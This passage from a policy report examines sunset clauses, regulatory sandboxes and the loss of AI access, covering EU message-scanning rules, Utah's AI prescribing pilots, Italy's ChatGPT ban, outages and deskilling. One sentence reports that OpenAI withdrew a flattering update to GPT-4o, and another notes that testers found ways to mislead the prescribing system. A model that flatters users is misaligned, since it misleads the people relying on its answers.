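Both sides could find support in the evaluation. The companies had found a great deal of abuse material. But Microsoft had processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 to find about 26,000, or one in every 370,000. In *Chat control evaluation report*, Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the scanning, quotes the Commission as finding the data "insufficient" to judge whether the exemption was proportionate.

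#### How the exemption lapsed

The Commission proposed extending the exemption unchanged to April 2028, and the national governments agreed. On 11 March 2026 the Parliament voted 458 to 103 to extend it only to August 2027 and to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read (European Parliament, *Child sexual abuse online*, 2026). Negotiators reached an impasse on 16 March (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail*, 2026).

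On 26 March the European Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, and confirmed that the exemption would expire after 3 April. Two weeks earlier, a large majority of its members had voted for some form of extension, as had every institution involved. The exemption lapsed because the institutions could not agree on which form.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap kept scanning after the lapse. In Microsoft's *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety* (2026), they promised to continue voluntary action and complained that the lapse had made their legal position less clear. According to heise online's *Chat control*, the Commission's view was that companies could no longer proactively look for abuse in private messages, but an industry source thought the law was unclear and that scanning was not necessarily illegal. Lawyers expected more legal challenges,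 according to Tar's *Platforms face EU legal ‘gray zone’ to continue scanning* (2026).

The Commission did not want the scanning to stop either. In The Star's *EU warns urgent to patch legal gap on online child sex abuse* (2026), a spokesperson objected to leaving the protection of children to companies' business decisions and said Brussels was committed to keeping detection possible. When a permission expires, the activity loses its legal cover but does not automatically stop. Here, the companies believed in the cause and the enforcer sympathised with it. The police in New Orleans likewise kept requesting facial recognition searches after their department announced a pause.

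#### The effect on reports of abuse

Campaigners for the exemption often cite the earlier gap, from December 2020 until the exemption took effect. During that gap, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives the companies' reports, received about 58 per cent fewer from the EU, according to its *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026). The IWF, a British charity, points out in *EU Failure on Child Safety* (2026) that fewer reports mean less detection, not less abuse. It gives no corresponding figure for the gap in 2026.

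The old figure is a poor guide to the new gap because Facebook, now part of Meta, switched off its scanning of private messages in the EU in 2020, while Meta carried on in 2026. Meta accounts for more than 99 per cent of the items that the companies reported finding in the EU in 2024, excluding Yubo, which counts cases rather than items. The total therefore depends far more on whether Meta keeps scanning than on whether the law lapses or what the other companies do.

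Reports also fall for other reasons. The number of images, videos and other files in NCMEC's reports about the EU fell 49 per cent, from 5.24 million in 2022 to 2.65 million in 2024, while the exemption was in force throughout. Reports of grooming rose almost fourteenfold over the same period. Anyone measuring the effect of the 2026 gap will need to allow for these trends and to know how many reports led the police to a child or an offender.

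#### How it came back

The exemption returned within four months, through a procedure that made approval the default. At first reading, the Parliament rejects a proposal if more members vote against it than for it. At second reading, the text the national governments have adopted passes unless an absolute majority of all members votes against it, so absences help it pass.

| | 26 March 2026 | 9 July 2026 |
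|---|---|---|
| Votes against the exemption | 311 | 314 |
| Votes for the exemption | 228 | 276 |
| Votes needed to reject it | More than the votes for | 360 |
| Outcome | Lapse | The text survived |

More members opposed the exemption in July than in March, yet the outcome was the opposite. The European digital rights network EDRi, which campaigned against the exemption, blames the timing. The July vote took place in the last session before the summer break, and 112 members did not vote, according to its *The "Chat Control 1.0" saga* (2026). An amendment to ban scanning for grooming won 346 votes to 254 but failed because it was 14 votes short of the threshold.

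Members voted to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages from the exemption, a concession to critics that the governments had refused in March. After that change, a second attempt to reject the text failed by 276 votes to 286, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*. More of those voting therefore supported the amended exemption than opposed it, although EDRi's account focuses on the earlier vote. In Stan's view (*EU Parliament revives child-abuse scanning bill*, 2026), the encryption limit satisfied neither side.

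The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026) records that every government except Hungary's voted for the amended text on 23 July. The new exemption took effect on 31 July 2026 and runs until 3 April 2028, the date the Commission had originally requested. By waiting 17 weeks, the governments got almost everything they wanted except on encryption.

### Austin: an ending without a vote

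Austin's police piloted cameras that read the number plates of passing cars and check them against lists of wanted or stolen vehicles. The pilot needed the city council's approval to continue past its end date. In June 2025, after residents objected to the surveillance and to the risk that federal immigration officers would get the data, the city manager reportedly withdrew the renewal from the council's agenda. The pilot stopped at the end of that month.

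Because the default was expiry, opponents only had to make the vote look unwinnable or too unpleasant to hold. But ending the program this way left no official finding on whether the cameras were useful or harmful. No councillor had to take a position, and a future council can bring the cameras back without explaining what has changed. Stopping was also easy in practice because Austin's police had investigated car thefts without the cameras not long before and could still work that way.

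### What makes an expiry date effective

A default rule has to cover revival as well as renewal. The EU's exemption, which ended by default in April, survived by default in July. A sunset clause cannot stop a later legislature from passing the same permission again, but its drafters can at least check which procedure would apply, since a rule that counts absent members as consenting gives little protection.

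Each additional body that has to agree makes a lapse more likely, whether or not the system deserves to continue. If the Parliament and the national governments each had an independent 80 per cent chance of accepting a given text, both would accept it 64 per cent of the time, and adding a third such body would lower that to 51 per cent. The higher chance of a lapse is useful if the system is dangerous, but if it is a payment system that people depend on, legislators could come close to shutting down a service people need, as the Texans did with their medical board.

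Texas partly addresses this problem by normally giving an agency that the legislature abolishes a year to wind up its affairs. When permission for the welfare agency's software expires, the law could similarly bar new uses at once but give the agency a year to hire and train caseworkers. The legislature would have to fund the caseworkers in advance; otherwise, the agency would spend the year lobbying for a renewal. Companies scanning messages in the EU had no such period, so their scanning went from permitted to legally doubtful overnight.

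Evaluations need to arrive early enough for legislators to use them. The new EU exemption, *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), requires companies to file their first reports within six months and further ones by 31 January each year. The report due in January 2028 will come nine weeks before the exemption expires. Legislators had 15 weeks between the Commission's last proposal and the April 2026 deadline, and that was not enough. So they will have to rely mostly on the January 2027 reports, which can cover only the first few months of the new regime.

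An evaluation also has to be capable of giving a clear answer, and people have to agree beforehand on what would count as one. Amsterdam's alderman would continue Smart Check only if it was certain not to discriminate, so an ambiguous result was enough to end it. France's legislators set no comparable test, so users who wanted more and deputies who wanted none could both cite the same evaluation.

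The remaining difficulty is that when a temporary permission is waiting for a permanent law, legislators must choose between keeping the existing arrangement and leaving a gap, and how well the system works has little influence on their choice. EU negotiators faced this choice in 2024 and twice in 2026. The IWF argues that children's safety should not depend on repeated last-minute deals, and wants a permanent framework. The EDPS and EDRi have used each deadline to press for limits on scanning, and they probably would not have won the limit concerning encryption without the deadlines.

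Legislators could separate the two questions by timing the temporary permission's expiry to suit its own evaluation and by stating in it what happens if the permanent law is late. For example, the permission might then continue only for matching known images, the best-tested use. As things stand, legislators will face the same choice again in April 2028. By then, an exemption intended to last three years will have been in force for well over six, with one gap.

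## Evaluations of regulatory sandboxes and staged pilots

A sunset clause sets a date for a decision, and regulatory sandboxes are meant to supply the evidence for that decision through supervised tests. Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, count more than 70 jurisdictions that had adopted sandboxes by the early 2020s. Researchers have some evidence that these schemes help companies, but much less on whether the schemes stop harmful products.

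### From application to exit

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first sandbox in 2016, for financial products. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, traces the idea to the government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, who took clinical trials of medicines as the model. A test has five steps:

1. **Application.** The firm shows that its product is new, could benefit consumers and is ready to test, and that it needs the sandbox to test it.
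2. **Testing plan.** The firm and an FCA case officer agree how many customers will take part, for how long, and what the firm will measure. The firm also writes an exit plan for closing the test early with as little harm to customers as possible.
3. **Permission.** The FCA usually grants an authorisation limited to the test. It can also give guidance or waive some of its own rules.
4. **Supervised testing.** The firm serves real customers, typically for up to six months, and reports to the case officer. In tests of automated financial advice, qualified advisers checked the software's recommendations.
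5. **Exit.** The firm submits a final report, then applies to have the limits lifted, changes the product or drops it.

The exit plan contributes most to keeping the test reversible, because the firm has to work out how it would look after its customers if the test ended before it takes any on. A welfare agency that wrote an exit plan before automating its decisions would have to name the caseworkers who would take over if the system were withdrawn.

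In its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), the FCA counted 146 applications in the first two rounds. It accepted 50, and 41 of those firms went on to test. About 90 per cent of the firms that tested in the first round were continuing towards a wider launch.

The FCA turns firms away for being unoriginal or unready, and a rejected firm can still seek ordinary authorisation, so the 96 rejections do not show that it stopped 96 harmful products. The 90 per cent figure is also ambiguous. The FCA may have chosen good firms, the tests may have fixed their faults, or nobody may have wanted to end a test that was going badly. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many tests ended early, who ended them and why.

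### More capital for the firms that get in

The best-known evaluation is *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, in which Giulio Cornelli and three other economists tracked investment in British financial technology firms. The FCA admitted firms in successive groups, so the economists could compare those already in the sandbox with firms that had not entered. Entering the sandbox raised the amount of capital a firm obtained by about 15 per cent and its probability of raising any capital by about 50 per cent.

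Staggered entry makes this better evidence than a simple comparison of sandbox firms with all others, because it helps separate the sandbox's effect from general market changes. But the FCA did not choose firms at random. It may have picked firms that were about to grow anyway, and firms may have applied when they were already preparing to seek investment. Comparing sandbox firms with applicants the FCA narrowly rejected would deal better with the first problem. The result also doesn't show whether total investment rose, because the extra £300,000 might otherwise have gone to a rival outside the sandbox.

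The larger problem for reversibility is that investors and customers want different things. A lender that overcharged its borrowers could raise more money after entering a sandbox, and that would be a success by the study's measure.

Ahern finds little empirical research on what sandboxes achieve. Policymakers around the world have reported mixed results on competition. Ahern also notes that sandboxes take a lot of staff time to help a few selected firms, while an advice service could help many more.

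### Counting harm to consumers

Utah's sandbox for legal services came closer to measuring harm. The state's Supreme Court opened it in 2020 to let companies other than law firms, and unlicensed people or software, provide some legal help. The court's innovation office asked companies for regular data and looked for three kinds of harm: a client gets a bad legal result, fails to use a legal right, or buys an unnecessary service. The office reported fewer than one complaint of harm per thousand services.

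The complaint rate is reassuring about obvious failures, but clients often can't tell that they have received bad advice. A tenant wrongly told there is no defence against an eviction may move out and never complain. Ordinary lawyers don't report complaints per service, so the rate could be better or worse than what clients would have faced without the sandbox.

A stronger evaluation would have independent experts check a random sample of the work and a similar sample from conventional providers. It would also report how many services the regulator restricted or closed as a result.

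### The EU's rules for testing AI

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to open an AI sandbox or join a shared one. Amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027 and allowed the European Commission's AI Office to open its own sandbox for certain systems.

Few countries were close to ready for the first deadline. In mid-2025 Ahern found that only Spain had a sandbox running under the Act. Five other countries were building one and four had announced plans, while most of the rest had published nothing detailed. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, still treated Spain as the most advanced in April 2026. The Commission must also issue detailed rules for running the sandboxes, and these were still a draft when *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues,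 2026) described them.

Spain chose 12 of 44 applicants for its regulatory sandbox and began testing in April 2025. The systems included tools for assessing credit, recognising faces and matching job applicants to vacancies. By December the Spanish authority had used the experience to publish guidelines for other companies, which is evidence that regulators can learn something useful from a sandbox. The selection criteria included how innovative the product was, so the 32 rejections are not evidence that those systems were dangerous.

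Article 60 of the EU AI Act also lets companies test high-risk AI on real people outside a sandbox. It now covers AI in products such as medical devices, as well as uses such as deciding who gets public benefits.

| | Test in a sandbox | Real-world test outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | The authority and the company agree a plan | The authority approves the company's plan, and 30 days of silence counts as approval unless national law rules that out |
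| Time limit | Set in the plan | Six months, which the company can extend by six more if it notifies the authority and explains why |
| Who can stop it | The authority, temporarily or permanently, if nothing can adequately reduce a significant risk | The authority, or the company itself |
| What follows | An exit report on the results | The company reports the outcome to the authority |

Chapter VI of the EU AI Act sets the rules for sandboxes. A company in a sandbox remains liable for damage to other people, but authorities cannot fine it under the Act if it follows the sandbox plan and their guidance in good faith. It receives an exit report, which does not certify compliance but can speed up the conformity assessment, the check a high-risk system must pass before it goes on sale.

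Under the EU AI Act, a company testing an AI system outside a sandbox must report any serious incident it discovers and reduce the risk at once. If it can't reduce the risk, it must suspend the test until it can, or end it. It must also have a procedure for promptly recalling the system. Authorities can make unannounced inspections, and Article 76, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, lets them suspend or terminate a test that breaks the conditions.

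Under *Article 60*, in RGPD's copy of the law, participants can withdraw from a test at any time without giving a reason or being penalised, and can ask the company to delete their personal data. They must normally give informed consent to take part. Police may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved.

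If a claimant uses the right to withdraw from a test of the welfare agency's software, the agency still has to decide the claim, so it needs a caseworker who can do it. The rule therefore requires the agency to keep a fallback for as long as the test lasts, but not after launch, when far more claimants would need it.

The Act also requires that people can effectively reverse and disregard the AI's predictions, recommendations and decisions during the test. Article 61, as reprinted by Springlex (2024), requires the company to tell participants how to request this. An agency could formally reverse a wrongful refusal within a week, but the claimant might already have lost their tenancy. The safest way to comply would be to let caseworkers make the actual decisions and compare the software's answers with theirs afterwards.

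A test ends by default after six months, or a year at most, but it can also begin by default in countries that treat an authority's silence as approval. There, an authority that can examine ten plans a month and receives fifteen would let five through unread. Ahern sees limited capacity as one obstacle, because authorities need staff who understand the technology, product safety and fundamental rights, and must coordinate with the regulators of data protection, equality and consumer law. Ahern also warns that national sandboxes may interpret the Act differently, which would let companies seek out the least demanding ones, and calls for common EU rules and guidance to prevent this.

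The sandboxes should eventually produce better evidence than the FCA's early figures. National authorities must publish annual reports, or summaries of them, that cover incidents and lessons learned. But a company's exit report will be made public only if both the company and the authority agree.

### Utah's AI prescribing pilots

Utah has gone further than the EU by suspending some of its ordinary rules. In October 2025, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and its professional licensing division signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI renews prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) examines the agreement, in which the state promised not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company for these renewals. Patients can still sue if the AI harms them.

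A patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The software checks a national prescription database for a more recent dose, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. It either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It cannot start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled drugs. The medicines it covers range from vitamin D to blood thinners such as apixaban.

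The contract, which the state published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out three stages of physician review. In October 2026 Utah began a similar pilot with Nolla Health, whose AI issues new acne prescriptions from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, published in *Becker's Hospital Review* that month, describes the pilot's stages.

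| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approves every prescription before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Physician reviews a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |
| Chance that stage one includes a fault affecting 1 patient in 500 | 39% | 18% |
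| Chance that stages one and two include it | 92% | 63% |

The last two rows are calculations that assume one prescription per patient. A reviewer would also have to notice the fault. Nolla's smaller numbers are easier to defend because an unsuitable acne cream is usually less dangerous than an unsuitable blood thinner. But a clinician originally chose the medicine for Doctronic's patients, which may not be true for Nolla's.

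Staging lets the state learn about the AI before patients depend on its judgement. In stage one, a physician can block a bad recommendation and still record that the AI made it. This avoids much of the trade-off in Gans's model, where finding a fault requires exposing people to it.

#### What the first results show

After about three months, Doctronic was still in stage one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public status page, reported no serious safety incidents. Where physicians had disagreed with the AI, the company rated the risk to patients as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misleading the system, though the office thought they were unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

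On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) notes that a physician was reviewing every decision and that the board's role was advisory. It adds that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. Amsterdam's Participation Council could likewise object to Smart Check but not stop it.

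Results from the first five months of Doctronic's prescription refill pilot in Utah came out in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that the AI passed the other 28 per cent to a physician.

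The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and physicians disagreed with 9 per cent of those recommendations, or about 6.5 per cent of all cases. If that rate held in stage two, about 65 of the next 1,000 patients would receive a renewal that a physician would have questioned, and the physician would see it only afterwards. Many of these disagreements may be trivial. However, the 91 per cent agreement rate slightly overstates the AI's overall skill, because it leaves out the harder cases that the AI did not try to decide.

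The American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone cannot establish that the tool is safe to use independently, and pointed out that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. This is a good objection, because a physician reading the AI's summary may miss the same warning sign the AI missed. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review, which would be stronger evidence if its physicians assessed patients without first seeing the AI's answer. In May the office also considered making the pilot conditional on access to patients' existing health records (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026).

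The absence of serious incidents is weak evidence of how the AI would do alone, because physicians approved every renewal. The record of disagreements is more informative, and would be more useful if the state published how many disagreements could have caused serious harm.

#### Moving back a stage

The Doctronic agreement lists measures for each stage, such as how often physicians agree with the AI and how often pharmacists ask for a physician's review. It does not set the levels the company must reach, and it has no rule for returning to an earlier stage. The office could still order a return under its power to prescribe extra safeguards, and either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason. But nobody can say in advance what finding would lead the office to act. Cruise faced a similar uncertainty during its suspension in California.

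A rule might require physicians to go back to approving every renewal after one serious error, or if their rate of agreement with the AI fell below a set level. The rule would work only if the checks were likely to find the errors. If the AI issued 1,000 renewals in a month and ten were seriously wrong, a 5 per cent sample would include at least one of the ten about 40 per cent of the time, and a 10 per cent sample about 65 per cent. Pharmacists and patients might report other errors, but the state should not count on them to do so quickly. Checking more of the renewals for riskier medicines and fewer of the rest would help without raising the total number of reviews.

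Going back also becomes harder as the service grows. In stage one, the company needs enough physicians for the first 250 patients. If it later issued 10,000 renewals a month and sampled 5 per cent, physicians would review 500. Returning to full review would immediately require 20 times as many reviews. The company could pause new requests instead, but patients would then need to get their renewals elsewhere. The state could keep full review possible by limiting the number of patients to what a reserve of physicians could handle. This limit would also be a hard quota of the kind that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend.

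The pilot is fairly easy to end at its present size. Patients can ask their own doctor for a renewal, and no AI approval lasts more than 90 days. Doctors are a weaker fallback in rural areas. Doctronic's proposal reported that all but five of Utah's counties had a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some places. The shortage is a reason to try the AI, but patients might also come to depend on it as a result. If clinics responded by cutting the staff who handle refills, the service would be much harder to end in two years than it is now.

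### Advertisement or exit point?

Critics argue that sandboxes signal official approval. Ahern cites concerns about "risk-washing", in which taking part makes a product look safer than anyone has shown it to be. Utah tried to prevent this in its agreement with Doctronic, which states that the state does not endorse the company's technology and bars the company from mentioning the agreement in advertising without permission. But in January 2026, before there were any results, the Utah Department of Commerce issued a press release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, that presented Utah as the first state to "safely evaluate" such a system.

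The fundraising study gives this criticism some support. If investors put more money into firms that a regulator has admitted, they are probably treating admission as a good sign about the firm, or at least about its legal prospects. Patients and customers may do the same, though they are less able to check.

A sandbox can also create support for making its permissions permanent. Participating firms attract investors, hire staff and gain users, all of whom lose something if the permission ends. Coate and Morris's model suggests that the extra investment would make these firms fight harder to keep their permission. The aim in Utah is to "prove out the concept" and then take the data to legislators, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*. Officials who set out to prove a concept may find it hard to report that it failed,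 although Utah's have said they have no stake in the outcome.

Defenders reply that regulators would learn less from the alternatives. If Utah had kept its ban, nobody would know how often physicians overrule this AI on real requests. If it had legalised AI renewals outright, it might have found out only after patients had relied on them. The agreement also expires after 12 months unless the office approves an extension before then. It can be extended only once, by up to 12 months. When it expires, the ordinary rules apply again unless the state acts.

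The reply is convincing about knowledge but less convincing about exit, because a regulator with the right to stop a test may not use it. Utah's refusal to suspend Doctronic doesn't show whether the state would use that right, since the physicians' review made the immediate risk low. Stopping a test would be harder if the AI were working without prior approval, patients liked it and the evidence became unfavorable. The most useful figure for judging any sandbox would be the number of tests the regulator ended against the company's wishes, along with what the regulator had found.

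Utah could also require a full report before it decides whether to extend Doctronic's agreement. Doctronic must request an extension at least 30 days before the agreement ends, but its final report on harm, complaints and lawsuits is not due until 30 days after it ends. The office has to decide from monthly reports and whatever its independent review has found by then. If a full report were due three months before the end, the medical board and anyone else who objects could examine it while the state could still refuse the extension.

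## Experiments and natural experiments: what happens when AI is taken away

Utah has not had to take Doctronic's AI away from patients who rely on it, so its pilot cannot show how hard that would be. But other people have lost access to AI systems they were using. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, outages regularly cut users off for a few hours, and in 2026 the US Department of Defense set out to remove one company's models from its systems.

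Some of these people lost only convenience, because they could still do the work to the same standard but took longer. Others may have lost skill, so that they did worse without the AI than before they had used it. If a welfare agency's caseworkers have lost only convenience, it can withdraw its software by hiring more caseworkers. If they have lost skill, it also has to retrain them, and until it does, its fallback is weaker than you would expect from the number of staff.

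### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italian internet addresses that day and restored it on 28 April, after adding age checks and letting people object to the use of their data. The ban surprised nearly everyone and had nothing to do with how well ChatGPT worked, so researchers could compare Italians with similar people elsewhere in Europe who kept their access.

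Two teams studied programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Kreitmeir and Raschky published their first results, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), while the ban was still in force, then replaced them with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). In *Beyond Code* (2025), Bonabi, Bana and colleagues followed programmers throughout the ban and for four weeks afterwards. A third team studied financial analysts in a working paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), and then in a journal article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

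| Study | People compared | Part of the ban covered | Main result in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 draft | Over 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France | First five working days | Software releases down about 50% for two days, then back to normal |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | First four working days | No reliable change in overall output |
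| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal | All four weeks | Output down 6.4% |
| Bertomeu and colleagues | 177 analysts covering 112 Italian companies | All four weeks | Analysts 10.9% less likely to issue a forecast |

The 50 per cent figure is the most striking and the least reliable. It covers only releases, the finished versions that programmers publish for others to download. On an average day about 2.4 per cent of the programmers published one, and the ban cut that share by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their work showed no reliable change, and programmers who listed no employer or other organisation showed no effect.

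The two later studies disagree about beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that programmers with newer accounts did slightly more without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing anything on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points, from roughly 23 per cent, and project owners accepted more of their edits. Beginners may have been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. In a test the paper cites, ChatGPT got 52 per cent of 517 programming questions wrong, and readers overlooked the errors 39 per cent of the time. But Bonabi and colleagues, who studied the whole ban, found that ChatGPT raised beginners' output more than experienced programmers'.

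Both findings could be right, because a beginner may get more done in the first few days without a chatbot, then get stuck on a harder problem in the third week. The studies also define output differently, so the length of the ban may not explain the disagreement.

Neither team knew which programmers had been using ChatGPT, so both averaged its users with programmers the ban didn't affect. If a quarter of Italian programmers used it, a 6.4 per cent fall across all of them would mean a fall of about 26 per cent among users. Many users also got round the ban. Google searches for VPNs, which disguise a user's location, jumped in Italy, as did use of the anonymous browsing network Tor. GitHub's own AI assistant, Copilot, stayed available throughout. Both studies therefore measured the effect of losing one tool when programmers could easily find another.

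Bertomeu and colleagues' study of analysts makes a tighter comparison, between analysts in Italy and foreign analysts covering the same companies. Bad news about a company should have affected both groups. The analysts in Italy issued fewer and less accurate forecasts, and the effects were larger among those whose earlier reports read as if AI had helped write them. This is good evidence that losing ChatGPT was the cause. However, only about a third of the 177 analysts worked in Italy, so the finding is based on roughly 60 people.

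Bertomeu and colleagues also reported in the working paper that Italian companies in the industries most exposed to AI lost about 9 per cent of their market value relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. This loss reflects investors' fears rather than lost output. The companies' share prices did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which suggests that investors were worried about further regulation as well as the four weeks without ChatGPT. The Italian stock market as a whole did not react.

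### When the service fails

Outages happen far more often than bans. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a register of failures since January 2025 at AI companies and the services around them. It includes 709 disruptions to developers' use of AI models that lasted between an hour and a day, averaging under four hours.

Wu used the register to study people who write trading bots for the Ethereum blockchain. These bots look for small price differences and trade on them automatically. Ethereum publicly records both the release of a new bot and every trade it makes, so Wu could observe separately how outages affected writing bots and running them.

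On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing a new bot fell by about a third, with a margin of error from 8 to 51 per cent. Releases were down by a third again two days later, probably because the outage had also delayed bots at an earlier stage of development. Over four days, they were about 15 per cent below normal. The same developers released other kinds of software at their usual rate. Bots already running made 99 per cent of their usual price-difference trades during outages, because they do not consult an AI model while they trade. Another type of trade, the forced sale of borrowers' collateral, did fall during outages, and Wu could not establish why.

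How an AI outage would affect the welfare agency depends on where it uses AI. If every claim goes to a hosted model, an outage stops decisions immediately. If programmers use AI only to maintain ordinary software, payments continue during an outage, and the agency may not notice that it depends on AI until the legislature changes a benefit rule and nobody can rewrite the software without AI.

Investors also traded less during ChatGPT outages. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied eight major outages between February and August 2023. Trading on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6 per cent below average during these outages, according to Singapore Management University, where the authors worked. The drop shows that people used ChatGPT to trade, but not that they were worse off without it, since many small investors would do better if they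 traded less.

An organisation can learn from outages at no extra cost. If the agency recorded how many claims its caseworkers completed during each outage and later checked a sample for errors, it would have an ongoing test of its fallback. Most outages are too short to test whether staff could manage without the system for a week.

### Skill after the AI has gone

Using AI can leave people better at their jobs. Wu cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support staff who had worked with an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant went down, the staff kept most of the speed they had gained, apparently because they had learned its methods.

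Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found the opposite in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). They ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish secondary school over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Pupils practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, or with only their books and notes. All then took a test without help.

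| Practised with | Score in practice, compared with books and notes | Score in the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | About the same |

Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the ordinary chatbot caused the lower test scores. The pupils had failed to gain a skill, rather than lost one, because they could copy answers instead of working them out. The welfare agency faces this risk with new caseworkers who train alongside its software, as Ide's model of automation and early-career work would predict. The tutoring version avoided the harm without improving test scores, so the design of the software matters as well as whether people use it. The test came straight after practice, so it did not measure whether the gap lasted.

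Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues came closer to measuring lost skill in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Four Polish clinics had introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen during a bowel examination. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the software, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

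This looks like lost skill, because the doctors had once done better at the same task, but the study has no comparison group, so something else may have changed at the clinics. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, which may have left less time or attention for each. Even with the software, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower share than they had found without it in the first period. Lost skill alone would not explain that unless the software gave very little help, so a heavier workload or a healthier group of patients probably accounts for part of the fall.

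A better study would test people before they start using AI and again later without it, and would compare them with colleagues who never used it. The Turkish experiment had the comparison group, and the Polish study had the earlier measurement. Neither measured how quickly people improve after the AI is removed, which an agency planning to withdraw AI most needs to know. If caseworkers regained their old accuracy after two weeks of practice, deskilling would be a minor problem, but if it took two years, the agency would need to keep some of them working without AI the whole time.

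Finding out how losing AI affects people's performance requires testing them, not just asking how they feel. Diary studies such as *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), which followed knowledge workers who went without AI tools, capture frustration and disrupted routines well. But a doctor who misses more growths may not notice, and so wouldn't record it in a diary.

### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

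Some users mourned an AI model for reasons unconnected with work. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu without warning. OpenAI had already withdrawn a flattering update to GPT-4o in April. Users protested online under the slogan #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. The company retired it from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

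*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something like one. In others, users described a practical loss. They said they had spent months learning the model's quirks and building prompts and routines around them, and that GPT-5 made that effort worthless. About 6 per cent of the posts expressed both attachment and practical loss.

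A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted about 57,000 posts by theme. Around 30 per cent concerned people's experiences with the model or their trust in OpenAI, and 11 per cent the campaign. Users also criticised the length of notice, the pace of the retirement and the readiness of the replacement, all of which a company can change without keeping an old model for ever. Comments collected in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) range from a Japanese user who cried all morning to an English speaker who found GPT-5 worse at reasoning. Both wanted to be able to choose the earlier model.

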